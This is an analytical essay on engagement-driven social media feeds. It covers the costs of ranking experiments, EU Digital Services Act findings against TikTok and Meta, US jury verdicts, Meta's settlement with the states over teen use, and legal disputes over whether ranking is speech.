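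When a platform stops ranking by engagement altogether, people use it less, and the drop can grow with time. Cunningham and colleagues report that in one Facebook test of a roughly chronological feed, time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent over three months was on average 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A short test can therefore understate how much use a platform would lose by abandoning engagement ranking, just as it can miss the benefit of demoting clickbait.

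Adding a modest term for quality or survey responses to the ranking formula costs much less and may eventually pay for itself. Suppose an app earns $100 million a month. A change lowers revenue by 0.5% for three months, then raises it to 0.2% above its old level. The company loses $1.5 million in the first three months and gains $200,000 in each month after that, so it breaks even ten and a half months after the change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, when this one would only have lost money.

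A long-term holdout experiment can correct this. The company keeps a random group of users on the old version while everyone else gets the changes, then compares the two groups. Moehring and colleagues recommend running each experiment for at least 12 months, with a new group each year. They suggest comparing how many users are still active after one, six and 12 months, what users say about their experiences, and signs of harm such as lower well-being.

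A yearly holdout measures the combined effect of everything the company changed, possibly including hundreds of adjustments to the ranking, so it cannot show which changes helped. A company could also make its new feed look good by neglecting the old one, for instance by not retraining the models the holdout group depends on. Moehring and colleagues want an independent auditor to check for this. If the company judges the result only by who is still active, it may mistake habit for satisfaction even after a year.

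Even a patient company may not adopt a feed that its users prefer, because investors look for growth every quarter and product teams are rewarded for gains they can show quickly. Users' satisfaction with a whole platform is also very hard to change. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" was a huge change to its ranking, but in one test it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. A team that has to show results in a two-week test will choose a measure that responds faster.

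The company may also gain nothing from being right that users would like a calmer feed better. If they would have stayed anyway because their friends are there, they get the benefit and the company loses advertising revenue. Nor does anyone pay Meta for benefits to society, such as voters disliking each other slightly less.

### Who decides which values count

Critics of these alternatives object that a company or a few researchers would decide what is good for everyone else. The objection is strongest for feeds meant to change how people feel about politics. Stray and colleagues accept that their work raises serious ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict more constructive without getting rid of it. But one of their feeds moved down posts expressing moral outrage, which is sometimes a reasonable response to injustice, and people with less power may need it to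 get noticed.

Engagement is not a neutral alternative, because it favours whatever people react to. It does have the advantage that the company doesn't have to decide which values, such as compassion, its feed should promote. Moehring and colleagues cite research listing more than 30 values that a feed could promote, and acknowledge that people disagree about which, if any, it should.

When a platform surveys its users, the company still writes the questions, so the results can make its own judgement look like the public's. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question that justifies a controversial change.

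Moehring and colleagues suggest that a small group of users could study the options at length and decide what the feed should aim for, much as a jury does. They also want platforms to offer several feeds. People with different values could then choose different feeds, though most would probably keep the default. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

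## Laws and lawsuits over engagement-driven design

A company that would lose money by changing its feed has little reason to do so without legal pressure. For years, social media law dealt mainly with which posts were illegal and who was liable for them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so someone harmed by a post can usually sue its author but not the platform.

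Lawyers responded by suing over the product's design instead. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of boys killed in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because Snap had designed the filter itself, and the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. Social media companies also design infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications themselves. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts applied this distinction between design and users' posts to Instagram. It ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design and run their products, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

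### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) directly addresses the design of online platforms. It puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess "systemic risks" from the design and use of their services, including risks to mental and physical well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks.

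Article 38 requires each recommender system to have at least one version that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed or a list of the most popular videos would qualify. But the platform can keep the personalised feed as the default, so Article 38 only affects people who find the other version and choose it.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has used Articles 34 and 35 against three sets of design choices. On 6 February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender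 system. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The first two changes are easy to check, but the third is so vague that a company could meet it on paper by giving predicted satisfaction a tiny weight, while leaving its feed almost unchanged.

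The third set of findings, on 6 November, concerns what the Commission calls the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's For You feed. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. A Commission official told journalists that the case was "addressing a business model", and officials called it their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026). This slightly overstates how new the challenge is, because the Commission had already asked Meta to change its recommender system in July. TikTok rejected the new findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

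One complaint is that TikTok can keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user taps "Not interested" (Loupia, 2026, *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*). The audit by Kaplan and colleagues only partly supports this, because the button worked well unless the account went back to watching the subject. The audit covered cooking, fitness and betting, so TikTok may handle sadness or dieting differently. Amnesty International's two studies, which are closer to the Commission's concern, found that the feed can draw children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content, according to Dittmer (2026) in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*.

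### Preliminary findings are not decisions

None of the three cases had produced a final decision by mid-November 2026. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing before it decides whether they broke the law. Only a final decision can lead to a fine, which the DSA caps at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that level of sales, the cap would be about $11 billion.

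The Commission took about 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a decision in its case against X, according to Julian Morgan's essay *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). At that pace, decisions would come in about July 2027 on TikTok's addictive design, December 2027 on Meta and April 2028 on rabbit holes. Appeals could add years, or the cases could end sooner in a deal. In December 2025, the Commission closed another part of its TikTok investigation, on advertising transparency, by accepting binding commitments, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*.

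Morgan thinks the legal basis is weak. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to have known what to do, and the DSA never mentions infinite scroll or autoplay. A duty to reduce risks to mental well-being does not clearly include a duty to switch off autoplay by default. The Commission could have published guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting minors, but it has not. Morgan suspects that the Commission is using the findings to open a negotiation, which could get it some design changes without a court ruling on whether it had the power to demand them.

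The Commission has a reasonable answer to part of this. Article 35 lists changes to design and recommender systems among the possible measures, and the press releases give autoplay and infinite scroll as examples of what to change. The charge of failing to assess risks is also easier to defend than the demand for particular remedies. A company that ignored its own data on children's use at night could have broken Article 34 even if that use later proved harmless.

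In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out that the November findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds. But without a binding rule, each platform can argue that its feed is different. Dittmer wants clear design rules for this reason, and the Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could contain some.

### Two verdicts in March

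American courts have moved faster than the Commission. On 25 March 2026, the Los Angeles jury in Kaley's case found Meta and Google negligent, meaning they had harmed her by failing to take reasonable care. It awarded her $6 million and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on Google's YouTube. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June.

Meta's share is $4.2 million, which it earns in about nine minutes. The verdict did not require Meta to change Instagram's design, because Kaley had sued for money. The verdict matters because many similar lawsuits are still awaiting trial, and both sides use the first trials to estimate what the others are worth.

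A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. That case was mostly about the sexual exploitation of children and what Meta told the public about safety, so it is weaker evidence of how juries see feeds. The state also asked a judge to order changes to Meta's apps, and it is not among the states that later settled.

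### What Meta agreed to change

Most of the other states had sued Meta too. Four of them went to trial together in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. They claimed that Meta had misled the public about risks, used features that caused compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). In the second week, the states showed an Instagram manager a slide from a 2023 presentation he had helped to write. It read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). He said he did not remember writing it.

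The settlement came the next morning, and the judge approved it within hours, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Meta denied liability but will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Other published totals range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion.

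Meta's third-quarter charge of $9.89 billion is smaller than the guaranteed payments, probably because money due in several years is worth less than money today. Ten equal yearly payments of $1.22 billion, starting immediately, would be worth about $9.9 billion today at an interest rate of 5%.

Most of the changes apply to users aged 13 to 17 and limit when and how long they can use the apps:

| Feature | What Meta must do for teenagers | If rivals accept similar terms |
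|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Limit of two hours across Instagram and Facebook | One hour |
| Night | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Notifications | Silence them during school hours and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | – |
| Pauses | Interrupt after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total | – |
| Autoplay | Offer a clear option to turn it off | – |
| Personalised feed | Offer a chronological feed instead | – |

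Only a parent can lift the daily limit and the night block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The limits last for five years, or ten if the stricter version takes effect.

Only the change in the last row affects how the feed ranks posts, and it is among the weakest in the table. A teenager who does nothing will still see posts ranked by predicted engagement. The privacy group EPIC notes that parents can make the feed chronological or turn off autoplay by default, which may help children whose parents are willing to open the settings. Judging by Meta's experience with the option to hide likes, few other teenagers are likely to switch.

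Meta has also agreed to hide like counts on teenagers' posts, and this time the default is on the side of the change.

### State laws on addictive feeds

California and New York have tried to change the default feed by law. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), which became law in 2024, bans platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. At first the ban applied only when the platform knew that the user was a minor. From January 2027, platforms have to make reasonable efforts to work out who is an adult.

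The definition of an addictive feed is very broad. It covers roughly any feed that uses information about a person or their device to select or order users' posts, with exceptions such as search results and accounts the person has asked to see. It does not depend on whether the feed is hard to stop using. A feed that ranks posts by whether a 15-year-old would be glad to have seen them would therefore count as addictive, but an endless chronological feed with autoplay would not.

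Such a crude distinction has a practical justification. A regulator can check whether a feed uses personal information far more easily than whether it exploits temptation, and a company would always say that its own ranking served users well. But the law discourages better-ranked feeds along with worse ones, although parents can still allow both.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, requires a parent's consent before a platform can give someone under 18 a feed based on their data, or send them notifications about that feed between midnight and 6 a.m. These requirements take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the regulations.

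The industry group NetChoice challenged the California law before it took effect. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of the law in place and said that NetChoice could not argue on behalf of each of its members, because the outcome might depend on how each company's feed worked. Meta then sued on its own behalf, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges what it calls the law's "personalized feeds restrictions". In August 2026, a federal court declined to block the law. Such a ruling lets a state enforce its law while the case continues, but does not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

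### Whether ranking is speech

Platforms argue that choosing and ordering posts is expression, like editing a newspaper, so the First Amendment protects it from government regulation. The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), saying that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to include and how to arrange them. The court did not decide whether this also holds for a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour and not to the platform's own standards.

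X's published code shows how hard it would be to sort real feeds into these two groups. The predictions are based on users' behaviour, which makes the feed look like an automatic response, but the weights reflect engineers' judgements about what makes a good feed. A company that wants protection for its ranking therefore has reason to stress those judgements, but doing so may make it harder to claim that it only gives users what they want.

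The states' best reply is that a law like SB 976 applies regardless of what a post says, so it treats a video about sourdough the same as one about an election. Teenagers can still search for either video or follow the person who made it. Critics can answer that a 16-year-old also has a right to receive speech, and that she loses something when platforms may not recommend a subject she would never have thought to search for.

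A settlement avoids the question of whether the government could impose such changes by law, because Meta has accepted them voluntarily. Calvert reports the objection that the government could never have imposed some of them, and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". Meta was under pressure, since the four states at trial were seeking about $200 billion, but companies often settle under pressure, and Meta could have kept fighting.

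### Whether design can be separated from posts

The objection based on Section 230 is that claims about a feed's design are really complaints about users' posts. Nobody would spend an evening scrolling through blank pages, so any harm from scrolling must come from the posts. If lawyers can avoid Section 230 by calling a feed a product, they could do so in nearly every case, and platforms would have to remove anything that might lead to a lawsuit.

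This objection is weak for autoplay. In the Netflix experiment, people stopped watching sooner without autoplay even though they had the same programmes to choose from. The claim that notifications wake children at night also has little to do with the content of the notifications. A court can judge features like these without deciding whether any post was harmful.

Ranking is harder to separate from content because it involves choosing which posts to show. The Commission's rabbit hole case depends on what the videos are about, since hardly anyone would object to a feed that kept showing baking videos. An American court could easily see the same complaint as an attempt to hold TikTok responsible for its users' videos.

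The platforms' two defences also conflict. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, while the First Amendment argument treats the feed as the company's own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court drew on the First Amendment argument to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Another appeals court disagreed the next year in a case against Meta, describing the ordering of posts as part of what publishers do. The Supreme Court would have to settle the disagreement between the courts for the whole country.

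### Whether the science is strong enough

Companies can point out that doctors disagree about whether social media addiction exists, and that most evidence on young people comes from surveys taken at a single point in time. The Commission's statement that features "shift the brain" into autopilot sounds more certain than the research on interfaces justifies. Much of that research comes from trials with a few dozen adults.

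How much this matters depends on the legal claim. Kaley had to persuade a jury that the apps had harmed her in particular. Average effects are little help with that, because a small average can hide serious harm to a few people, and the existence of such people does not show that she was one of them. A state that accuses a company of misleading parents mostly has to compare what the company said with what it knew. For instance, Michigan Public reported that the states accused Mosseri of publicly promoting Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder when very few teenagers used it. That accusation did not require a medical definition of addiction.

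A regulator can act before the science is settled if the measure places little burden on users and is easy to reverse. Turning autoplay off by default is one such measure, since anyone who misses it can turn it back on. Blocking every teenager from an app for six hours a night is a bigger step, because some of them will be using it to talk to a friend in trouble.

### Which remedies fit the evidence

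The changes that courts and regulators want differ in how well they match anything that researchers have measured.

| Change | Who requires or wants it | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay off by default | Commission | Netflix sessions 18 minutes shorter, in a trial of 76 adults |
| Unpersonalised feed by default | California and New York, for minors | 35% less time on an Indian video app |
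| Unpersonalised feed as an option | DSA; Meta settlement | Few people change such settings |
| Daily time limit | Meta settlement | 22 minutes a day less among adults who set their own limits |
| No notifications at night or in school | Meta settlement | None of the experiments described earlier isolated notifications |

The best-supported way to cut time on an app is to remove personalisation for everyone in a group, and the settlement makes that optional. The settlement may still lead to a larger cut through its time limit, which teenagers cannot dismiss with one tap as they can most existing tools. But the limit is two hours, and a typical user may rarely reach it. Meta's milestone for 2026 was an average of 46 minutes a day on Instagram, although many teenagers probably use the apps for longer than average. The pauses will affect far more visits and resemble the one Kleinberg and colleagues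 suggested, but people may get used to them.

Rules that cover a whole age group can also ease the social pressure that Bursztyn and colleagues measured. If Instagram closes at midnight for everyone in a school year, none of them misses what the others are saying there. This works less well while TikTok and Snapchat stay open, and some of the time saved will move to them, as it did when users of the Indian app lost their personalised feed. The clause that tightens Meta's limits if its rivals join partly addresses this, but a daily limit of one hour on each of four platforms would still allow four hours a day.

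Nobody has yet evaluated the settlement's changes, because Meta is still introducing them. The Massachusetts Attorney General gives the company four to six months to introduce most of the protections for teenagers, a period that ends between late December 2026 and late February 2027. An independent auditor and the states will then assess whether Meta has built the features and how well they work. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries of the findings.

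The most informative test would be to give randomly chosen teenagers the pauses or the night block a few months before others. Meta has run far more complicated experiments to measure changes of a fraction of a per cent in visits. It could use its logs to check whether the first group spent less time on Instagram, but the study would also need to record their sleep and their use of other apps, because a teenager who leaves Instagram at midnight might watch TikTok until two and sleep no more than before.
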